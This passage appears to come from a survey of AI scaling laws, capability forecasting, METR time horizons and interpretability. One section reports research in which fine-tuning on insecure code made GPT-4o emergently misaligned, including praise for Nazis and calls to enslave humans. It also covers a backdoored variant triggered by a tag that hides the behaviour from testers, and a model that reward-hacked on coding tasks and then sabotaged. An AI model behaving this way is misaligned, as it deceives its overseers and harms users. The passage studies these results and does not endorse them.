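
The best-known forecast made with a scaling law is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company trained small models by the same method as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and fitted the formula

*L* = *aC*^*b* + *c*,

where *C* is computing power, *b* is negative and *c* is the floor. It then predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own internal code that was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any results from it, and reports that the prediction was very accurate.

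This prediction could have failed. But it is hard for outsiders to check, because the report shows the result on a chart without disclosing the computing power used or the size of the model. Companies are also more likely to publish forecasts that succeeded.

The forecast depended on a great deal of engineering, because a power law fitted to well-tuned small models does not predict the loss of a badly tuned large one. OpenAI therefore had to develop training methods that behave the same way at every size, which is the purpose of rules such as μP. The law also applies only to models made with the same recipe, and it forecasts their loss, not what they will be able to do.

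### Explaining the exponent by the shape of the data

A theory of scaling has to explain why the curve is a power law and what determines its exponent. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, started from the old problem of approximating a curve with straight pieces.

Suppose someone wants to describe the temperature along a road and divides the road into equal segments, with a straight line for each. With ten times as many segments, each is a tenth as long. A smooth curve departs from a straight line by an amount proportional to the square of the segment's length, so the error becomes 100 times smaller and the squared error 10,000 times smaller. For a map, which has two dimensions, making the patches a tenth as wide takes 100 times as many patches. In *d* dimensions it takes 10^*d* times as many. If each parameter pays for one patch, then

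loss ∝ *N*^(−4/*d*).

Networks with ReLU units produce functions made of flat pieces, and the usual loss for language models behaves like a squared error when the predictions are nearly right. The relevant *d* is the number of independent ways in which the data vary, which researchers call the data's intrinsic dimension, rather than the number of values in the input. A photograph of a rotating lamp may have a million pixels, but if only the lamp's angle changes between photographs, they lie along a one-dimensional curve.

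The formula would explain why exponents are small when data are complicated. With 53 dimensions, the exponent is about 0.075, so halving the loss takes roughly 10,000 times as many parameters. The formula would also explain why network design has so little effect on the exponent, as long as different designs find the same dimensions in the data.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula by training networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with between 2 and 19 inputs. They measured the dimension separately, from the distances between neighbouring points in the trained network's internal activity, and it agreed very well with the dimension implied by the exponent. The agreement was poor for language, where Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53 but the measured dimension was at least 90. The theory allows the loss to fall faster than the formula predicts if the function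 is unusually simple, so this result doesn't strictly refute it, but for language the theory gives only a loose lower limit on the exponent. The method also needs a trained network to measure the dimension, so it can't predict the exponent from the data alone.

Theorists also have to agree on which exponent for language to derive, because the value depends on the formula used. Kaplan's formula has no floor on the loss and gives 0.076, while Hoffmann's has a floor and gives 0.34. The two can describe similar curves. With unlimited data, Hoffmann's curve is about as steep as a floorless power law with exponent 0.11 at 100 million parameters, and 0.06 at a billion. But an exponent of 0.34 would imply a dimension of only 12, much further from the measured 90 than the dimension implied by 0.076.

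### Learning skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, derived power laws from different assumptions. They suppose that what a language model learns comes in separate pieces, called quanta, such as a fact or the ability to add, and that a model either has or lacks each one. Some quanta are useful much more often than others, and models learn the most useful first.

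A small example shows how this can produce a smooth curve. Suppose the skills are numbered from most to least common, and skill *k* is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*². The first skill then accounts for 61% of cases, the second for 15% and the third for 7%. If the loss is 1 when the model lacks the needed skill and 0 otherwise, the average loss is the combined frequency of the skills the model hasn't learned.

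| Skills learned | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.0060 |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 |

Each tenfold increase in learned skills cuts the loss about tenfold, which is a power law with exponent 1. More generally, if the frequency of skill *k* is proportional to 1/*k*^(1+α), the loss after learning *n* skills is roughly proportional to 1/*n*^α, because the total frequency of the unlearned skills shrinks at that rate.

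If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model ten times as large can hold ten times as many skills, and the loss falls as *N*^−α. If a network must also see a skill 100 times to learn it, rarer skills need more data. In the example, the hundredth skill is 100 times as rare as the tenth, so learning ten times as many skills takes 100 times as much data. The exponent for data is therefore 1/2 when the exponent for parameters is 1. In general, it is α/(1 + α).

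Michaud and colleagues checked that real networks can behave like this by training them on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether the number of ones among three particular digits is odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law, so some were much more common than others. The networks learned each subtask quite suddenly, but the total loss fell smoothly, with roughly the predicted exponents.

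The theory fits language less well, because in the Pythia family of language models, the loss on most tokens falls gradually over several model sizes. The theory can accommodate this if most tokens depend on several skills, but that assumption makes it harder to test. The researchers also sorted the models' predictions into groups that seemed to use the same skill, and found tentative evidence that the group sizes roughly followed the power law the theory predicts.

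The formula for data is a sharper test because it requires the data exponent to be smaller than the parameter exponent. Hoffmann's printed values meet this requirement. From a parameter exponent of α = 0.34, the theory predicts 0.25 for data, near the fitted 0.28. But with the corrected constants it predicts 0.26, and the fitted value is 0.37. Kaplan's exponents, 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data, also violate the requirement. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise reports that the quanta model does well for parameters but usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls during training. It proposes a variant in which the network learns skills strictly one after another, which makes the two exponents equal. The paper doesn't claim that this variant fully describes scaling either.

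### Crowded features and solvable models

Both of these explanations put the cause in the data. Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the cause lies in how networks store what they learn. Language models represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions for different features therefore have to overlap, and reading one feature picks up some interference from others.

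In a space with *m* dimensions, the squared overlap between two random directions averages 1/*m*. If interference is the main source of error, the loss should be inversely proportional to the width of the network for almost any distribution of feature frequencies. When depth increases in proportion to width, the number of parameters grows as the cube of the width, so the exponent for parameters should be about 1/3, close to Hoffmann's 0.34 and Besiroglu's 0.348. Liu and colleagues found that several families of openly available language models do have heavily overlapping features and a loss that falls about as predicted. The argument covers only model size and does not explain the exponent for data.

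The most rigorous results come from simpler models. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) distinguished two kinds of scaling. In variance-limited scaling, a small model already has far more data than it can use. Adding more brings its loss closer to a final value, and the remaining gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the amount of data for almost any dataset. In resolution-limited scaling, the resource that grows is the one in short supply, and the exponent depends on the data. For very wide networks, they showed that the exponent from Sharma and Kaplan's patches can also be calculated from the network's kernel.

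The kernel calculation resembles the sum over skills. As in Saxe's linear networks, the network learns the strong modes of the data first. If the strengths of the modes follow a power law, so does the loss from the modes it hasn't yet learned. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) works this out for linear and kernel regression. It shows that random variation in a limited sample has, on average, the same effect as a stronger penalty on large weights. One can therefore calculate as if the data were unlimited, using a corrected penalty. This is an example of what physicists call renormalisation, the absorption of small-scale fluctuations into a corrected constant. The exponent of the loss curve depends on the spectrum of the data and on whether parameters or examples are scarcer.

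These are real derivations, but they assume a fixed kernel and so leave out feature learning. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) says it remains unclear how the theoretical models apply to large language models. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists at least three rival explanations of resolution-limited scaling, and Liu's came later. All of them produce power laws, so observing a power law doesn't favor one over another, but a theory does gain support if it correctly predicts an exponent that wasn't used to build it.

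### Calculating an exponent in advance

In 2026 Cagnetta and colleagues attempted this for language. They asked how much of the preceding text a network can learn to use from a given amount of data. Words in a text are correlated even when they are far apart, but the correlation weakens with distance. In a text of *D* tokens, unrelated words also appear correlated by chance, and these chance correlations are about 1/√*D* in size. A network can learn only from correlations larger than that.

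Suppose that correlations weaken in proportion to distance. With a million tokens, chance correlations are about 0.001, so the real ones might stand out up to a distance of 1,000 tokens. With 100 million tokens, chance correlations are about 0.0001, and the real ones stand out up to 10,000. So 100 times as much data lets the network use ten times as much context. Suppose also that the avoidable uncertainty about the next word falls as context^−0.4. Ten times as much context then reduces it 2.5-fold, and a 2.5-fold reduction for 100 times as much data is a power law with exponent 0.2. If correlations fall as distance^−β and uncertainty as context^−γ, with β now describing the text and not Hoffmann's fit, then

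exponent for data = γ / 2β.

β and γ are properties of the text, so the formula doesn't have to be fitted to scaling curves. Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia articles, and the predicted exponents closely matched the measured ones. This is the nearest anyone has come to deriving a scaling law for language. But γ is hard to measure without a trained language model, since long passages almost never repeat exactly. The formula also gives only the exponent for data, so a developer would still need training runs to find the floor and the other constants. The models and datasets in the study were tiny compared with commercial ones.

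Also in 2026, Barkeshli and colleagues cast doubt on a premise that many of these theories share, that a power law in the loss must come from a power law in the data. They trained transformers on random walks between linked points in a network. Even when they chose the links so that the data contained no power laws, the loss still followed one. The data clearly do affect the exponent, because when they trained transformers on text from simpler and simpler language models, the exponents changed steadily. Theories can be tested against these exponents, which the study measured but did not predict.

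### Kepler before Newton

Simon and colleagues list neural scaling laws beside the empirical laws of physics, including those of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm. The comparison with Kepler is encouraging because his laws turned out to have a simple cause. In 1619 he published the rule that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last 5.2^1.5, or 11.9, Earth years, and it does. Kepler could not correctly explain the rule, but in 1687 Newton derived it from gravity. The exponent of 1.5 follows from gravity weakening with the square of distance, and the constant depends on the mass of the Sun. Newton could therefore apply the rule to Jupiter's moons by replacing the Sun's mass with Jupiter's. He could also explain why planets depart slightly from the rule, which is that they attract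 one another.

Like Kepler's laws, scaling laws were simple, accurate and useful before anyone could explain them. They also cover a far wider range. Kaplan's models differed in size by a factor of about two million, while Kepler's six planets differed in distance from the Sun by a factor of 25. But Kepler's exponent is the same for every planet, whereas exponents in deep learning depend on the data and even on how mistakes are counted. When Hestness and colleagues counted an image as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses, the exponent rose from 0.31 to 0.49. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

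Astronomy also offers a less encouraging precedent. In the eighteenth century, Johann Titius and Johann Bode popularised a formula for the planets' distances from the Sun. It was about 2% too high for Uranus, discovered in 1781, and almost exactly right for the asteroid Ceres, discovered in 1801, but it was off by nearly 30% for Neptune. Most astronomers now regard the formula as largely a coincidence. Scaling laws have much more evidence than this formula did, but successful forecasts alone can't show that a law has a deep cause or how far it will hold.

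Kaplan and colleagues made a better comparison, between their scaling laws and the laws of gases. Boyle found in the seventeenth century that halving a gas's volume doubles its pressure, and about two centuries later physicists derived this from the motion of molecules. Pressure, like loss, is an average over a vast number of small events. Kaplan's team hoped for a "statistical mechanics" that would explain their laws in the same way and show where they stop working.

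By that standard, the theory of scaling is still at an early stage. Theorists can derive power laws in several ways, and in one case they can calculate an exponent for small language models from the text itself. They can't yet predict how all the constants will change when the data change. Besiroglu and colleagues cite evidence that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower for higher-quality text, but developers still have to train another set of small models to find out how much lower.

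## Predicting abilities and behaviour rather than loss, 2022–2026

Developers can forecast a planned model's loss quite well, but they can't tell from the loss what the model will be able to do. By Hoffmann's formula, Chinchilla gave the correct next token a probability only about a twentieth higher, on average, than Gopher did. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60% and Chinchilla 67.5%. The formula has no term for exam questions, so nobody could have used it to calculate those scores.

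### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collected dozens of examples. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters got almost no three-digit additions right, and only the version with 175 billion could add numbers with four or five digits. If abilities appear this way, developers can't use tests on small models to predict what a large one will do.

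Experts also misread the flat part of such a curve. In a test called Word in Context, the model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected its basic design was at fault. Chinchilla failed too, but Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design and took about five times as much computing power to train as Chinchilla, beat chance.

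Wei and colleagues acknowledged that better training data or a different method can lower the model size at which an ability appears. In one experiment they cite, training models to follow written instructions worsened the performance of those with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and helped only at around 100 billion. Other researchers soon got the same benefit in smaller models of another design.

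### When ten tokens all have to be right

Some of these jumps may come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Chance of getting all ten right |
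|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

On a test with 100 questions, the first model would probably score zero and the second about 35. Someone who saw only those scores might conclude that the second model had acquired a new ability, although its accuracy on each token was less than twice the first model's. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) adds that the curve looks more abrupt when researchers have only a few model sizes to plot.

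Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that abilities can seem to emerge suddenly because of how tests are scored. They found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two scoring methods that give no credit for a near miss. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, its performance improved gradually with model size. Using more test questions, they also found that small models were already better than chance. They could make abilities seem to emerge suddenly in image networks, too, by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

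Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer fell while the score was still flat. But they pointed out that jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to pick one option, so compounding errors can't explain them all. They also couldn't use the smoother loss to predict where the jump would come.

Du and colleagues defended emergence more directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), arguing that a smooth score can improve without any gain in ability. The Brier score, for example, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, so lower is better. On a test with four options per question, each correct equally often, a model that always puts 100% on the first option averages 1.5, while one that always puts 25%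 on each averages 0.75. The second score is half the first, although neither model picks the right answer more often than chance.

Du and colleagues plotted test results against training loss instead of model size. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they concluded that abilities appear once the loss falls below a threshold, and that the threshold remains even when tests are scored on a continuous scale.

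The argument about scoring makes it much less likely that something abrupt usually happens inside the model, but it doesn't give the developer a forecast. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and a program with one wrong line may not run, so people often care about the harsh score that jumps. To predict that score, the developer needs to know how the smooth quantity will change and how it converts into success on the task.

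### Forecasting test scores

OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published forecast for one group was very accurate, and most of the others were nearly as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method could work because the smaller models sometimes solved the same problems, which gave OpenAI a success rate to extrapolate.

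The same report describes a trend that reversed on a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did very well.

To forecast a model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test, researchers must also predict the probabilities the model will give the wrong options. Suppose one model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong option 3%. A better model gives them 20% and 25%, and a third gives them 30% and 20%. The probability of the correct option rises tenfold between the first two models, but only the third answers correctly. Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that, across five families of models and twelve benchmarks, scores became less closely related to computing power at each step in the conversion from raw probabilities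 to accuracy.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often this kind of forecasting is feasible. They checked whether performance on 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues followed a simple formula based on the loss. It did on 18 (39%). On the others, performance got worse as the loss improved, changed direction, jumped, or was too noisy to show a clear trend.

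Small changes in the setup could also alter the result. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, one training dataset looked better than another when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, and worse when they measured it on computer code. Of the ten tasks that appeared in both Gadre's study and a later one, three followed different trends in the two studies. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, for instance, rose and fell in one but followed a clean curve in the other.

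The 39% figure comes from one set of fairly small models, some of them too weak for the tests, so it isn't a general success rate for forecasts. Lourie and colleagues expect that better methods may overcome some of the difficulties. Gadre and colleagues had also predicted the average error over many tasks well, using runs with a twentieth of the computing power. Averages over tasks are easier to predict than results on single tasks because the irregularities partly cancel, and loss is easier to predict for much the same reason.

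Some newer methods predict better by not relying on a simple formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network, trained on the training records of openly available models, that predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for the usual S-shaped curve, and it also worked on families of models that were not in its training data. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) keeps an explicit formula but uses both the computing power used in training and the length of the text a model receives.

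A developer can use these forecasts to decide whether to continue a training run. But the forecasting network needs results from earlier in the run, and nobody can read from its weights why one task improves and another doesn't. It also can't forecast an ability that no test measures.

### Trend lines for the most capable models

Outsiders can't fit curves to a company's unpublished small models, so they look at how the best models have improved over time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon using the method described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate, which falls on tasks that take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured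 in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take people two hours, though it usually finishes them much faster than people do. Its chance of success differs from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours, and among tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

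In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. METR also published doubling times for different periods, which can be used to project the horizon a year after that model's release.

| Models used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 | 92 hours |
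| Since 2019 | about 196 days | 1.9 | 19 hours |

One forecast is more than two working weeks and the other is two and a half days. After a second year they would differ by a factor of 22. Choosing between them requires a reason, beyond the curve itself, to think that the faster pace will or won't last. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the same data, attributed the speed-up to reinforcement learning and predicted slower progress from 2026 or 2027, because this kind of training would by then already take up a sizable share of computing budgets.

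Models then became too capable for the test to measure reliably. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks hard enough for the model to fail, and it had few long ones. Of the 31 long tasks in the January version, only five had a measured human time, and the rest relied on estimates.

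METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported results on an extended set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Astra came out about nine months after Claude Opus 4.5. By then the fast trend implied a horizon of 48 hours and the slow one about 15, so a 40-hour week is much closer to the fast trend. Doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase per year, so the expected slowdown had not yet arrived. This check is rough, because the tasks changed between the two measurements and the figure is second-hand.

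ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much METR's results depend on the times humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, so on the fast trend it would change the date at which models reach a given horizon by about four months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

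Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch assigns an ability to each model and a difficulty to each benchmark, choosing the values so that the differences between ability and difficulty reproduce the actual scores as closely as possible. Epoch can therefore compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, and can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones.

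Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reported that the best score on its index had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the best model thirteen months later should have scored about 166 at the new rate, or about 158 at the earlier one. Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra 167. OpenAI's version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

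The two trends also agree. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80% success. Fifteen points a year would then mean a doubling every four months, which is close to what METR measured. Both measures draw on tasks that a computer can mark, which makes their agreement less impressive.

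### Benchmarks and actual work

Naam argues that these trends overstate what models can do in real jobs. Using records from inside AI companies, he estimates that the time horizon for 80% success on real tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The forecasts based on Epoch's index were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. His OpenAI figure is adjusted for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

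OpenAI's figures have still improved quickly. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the share of such tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without help rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing software to serve models to users. OpenAI warned that employees may have changed which tasks they delegated as the agents got better, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

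METR had itself warned about this gap. Its contractors knew little about the projects they worked on and took longer than an expert colleague would. Models also do worse on tasks without clear marking criteria. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends but very different horizons in other fields, such as self-driving and operating a computer through its screen.

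The November update included work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A developer could not have inferred either result from knowing only that the horizon had reached a working week.

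### How forecasters have done

In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict benchmark results for the following June. They expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but it scored 50.3%. Their forecast for a benchmark on recognising actions in videos was much closer, at 73% against a result of about 75%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, skilled generalist forecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

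Other forecasts overestimated progress. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had models solving 85% of the problems in a software benchmark by that summer. In the discussion under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one commenter put the actual figure at about 75%. Another noted that the scenario's steepest curve reached a horizon of four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was only 25 minutes, and called this strong evidence against the curve. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview reached a four-hour horizon in early 2026. The curve was therefore only a few months too fast, at least on benchmarks.

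Forecasters also misjudged how much AI would speed up AI research. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes an estimate from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

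Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam also mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which growing spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, Greenblatt's forecast may have been closer than it seems.

Short extrapolations of broad averages, such as one-year forecasts of Epoch's index, have the best record so far. Forecasts of particular achievements have often been badly wrong. One would expect this pattern from forecasters who know the trend but not its causes.

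### A change in behaviour that nobody forecast

All of these forecasts concern what models can do. In Betley and colleagues' 2025 experiments, training models on the narrow task of writing insecure code led to broad misbehaviour, which shows how much harder it is to predict what a model tends to do.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. None of the examples referred to ethics, politics or AI. They then asked the model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The misaligned answers included praise for Nazis and calls for AI to enslave humans.

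Training on secure code had no such effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the misalignment. Insecure code alone was not enough either, because the effect was much weaker when users in the training examples requested the code for a class. A model trained to comply with harmful requests accepted more of them than the insecure-code model did, but gave far fewer misaligned answers to the open questions. This suggested that the insecure-code model had learned something other than complying with harmful requests.

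In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when a particular tag appeared in the request. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the tag was present and less than 0.1% of the time when it wasn't, so a tester who didn't know the tag would have found almost nothing wrong.

Before publishing the result, Betley and colleagues gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results highly surprising. Betley and colleagues wrote that a mature science of alignment would be able to predict such results.

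### Whether later explanations predict new cases

The most popular explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text, and that fine-tuning changes which of them it tends to imitate. A simplified calculation shows how this might work. Suppose a model starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 that the assistant is honest rather than malicious, and that a malicious assistant is ten times as likely to put a security hole in its code. Each insecure example multiplies the odds of malice by ten, so the odds are even after four examples and 100 to 1 in favour of malice after six. If the user has asked for insecure code for a class, an honest assistant is just as likely as a malicious one to provide it, so the odds don't change.

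This explanation has passed some tests. It implies that bad advice on other subjects should have the same effect, and in June 2025 Turner, Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. It also implies that researchers can prevent the effect by giving the model an innocent reason for the bad behaviour during training.

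Researchers at Anthropic tried this in November 2025 with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had then misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

So the explanation can predict the direction of an effect in cases that resemble the original, but not its size. Real fine-tuning is much slower than the calculation suggests, and Betley and colleagues saw a far weaker effect with 500 different examples than with 6,000. An open model trained on the same data gave misaligned answers about 5% of the time rather than 20%, and nobody derived either figure.

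The explanation also does not predict which character a dataset will bring out. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on outdated bird names from a nineteenth-century book, and it then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in that century. The explanation fits this result in hindsight, but it would also have fitted a model that only favoured old bird names, or one that imitated a modern historian.

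### What a theory would have had to derive

To predict the insecure-code result, a theorist would have needed to derive from GPT-4o and the 6,000 examples that about a fifth of the model's answers to certain unrelated questions would be misaligned, and almost none after training with the classroom requests. The theorist would have needed to know at least which broad tendencies the model could already represent, since fine-tuning seems to strengthen existing ones, and why gradient descent strengthened a broad tendency when a narrow habit of writing insecure code would have fitted the examples equally well.

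The second question is about inductive bias, like the choice between the two taxi firms. Soligo, Turner and colleagues investigated it by training a model to learn only the narrow habit, using a penalty for changes to its behaviour elsewhere. They found that the broad solution fitted the training data with a smaller change to the weights and was more stable when they disturbed it. This links the result to the older finding that gradient descent tends to find solutions with small weights. But they had to train both versions before they could compare them.

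With the neural tangent kernel, a theorist might be able to estimate the effect of fine-tuning before it takes place. If language models do stay close to the lazy regime during fine-tuning, the kernel of the original model approximately determines how much a training step on a piece of insecure code changes the answer to a question about ruling the world. The theorist would have to compute the kernel from the weights of the already trained GPT-4o, so this method would predict the result of fine-tuning but not of the original training. The theorist would also have to think of asking the model about ruling the world.

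## Reverse-engineering trained networks, 2020–2026

Even when researchers can't derive what a network will learn, they can still examine the trained network and work out how it produces its answers. They have done this almost completely for one small network, and that result is a useful standard for judging the later work on language models.

### A network that adds on a clock face

On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2, because the count starts again after 12. This is called modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do it on a clock with 113 numbers, from 0 to 112. They trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

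The trained network solves the task with trigonometry. The 12-hour clock is enough to show the steps:

1. Turn each number into an angle. At 30° per hour, 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle.
2. Add the angles, using the identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and a similar one for the sine. Here the cosine is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The total is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°.
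3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the gap between its angle and the total. The cosine reaches its peak of 1 when the gap is zero, so the answer 2, at 60°, gets the highest score.

The answers 1 and 3 come close, with scores of 0.87. On a clock with 113 numbers, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, and a little noise could put them ahead. The network avoids this by using several circles at once, with a different angle per step on each. Adding a second circle with 150° per step has this effect on the 12-hour clock:

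| Answer to 9 + 5 | Score at 30° per step | Score at 150° per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Nanda's network used five circles, or frequencies. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

It's easy to find patterns in a network's weights that have little to do with how the network works, so Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation by altering the network. A formula with a single frequency described the activity of 433 of the 512 hidden units well, and replacing those units with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Deleting everything except the five frequencies from the network's scores lowered the loss by 70%, so the part the explanation left out was slightly harmful noise. Removing the directions that carry the five frequencies to the output raised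 the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

### Watching a sudden ability develop

The network soon got every training pair right but still failed on most of the others. After about 10,000 training steps, its test accuracy rose quite suddenly to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had discovered this kind of delayed generalisation in 2022 and named it grokking.

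Judging by test scores alone, the network seemed to acquire the ability around step 10,000. Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, so they could check how much of the method was present earlier. They measured how well the network did with only those frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them.

| Training steps | Inside the network | Test performance |
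|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | It memorises the training pairs | Poor |
| 1,400–9,400 | The trigonometric method gradually forms | Still poor |
| 9,400–14,000 | The memorised answers disappear | Improves suddenly |

The networks had therefore largely learned the trigonometric method well before their test scores improved. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that noise from the memorised answers had obscured its effect. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, seems to cause the change, because the trigonometric method can fit the same data with smaller weights. The networks never grokked without some form of regularisation, such as weight decay. When they had enough training data, they generalised without a delay.

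This supports the view that an ability can develop smoothly while the scores stay flat. But the researchers could build their measures only because they had already reverse-engineered the trained network, and they acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when scores will jump.

### Why training finds this solution

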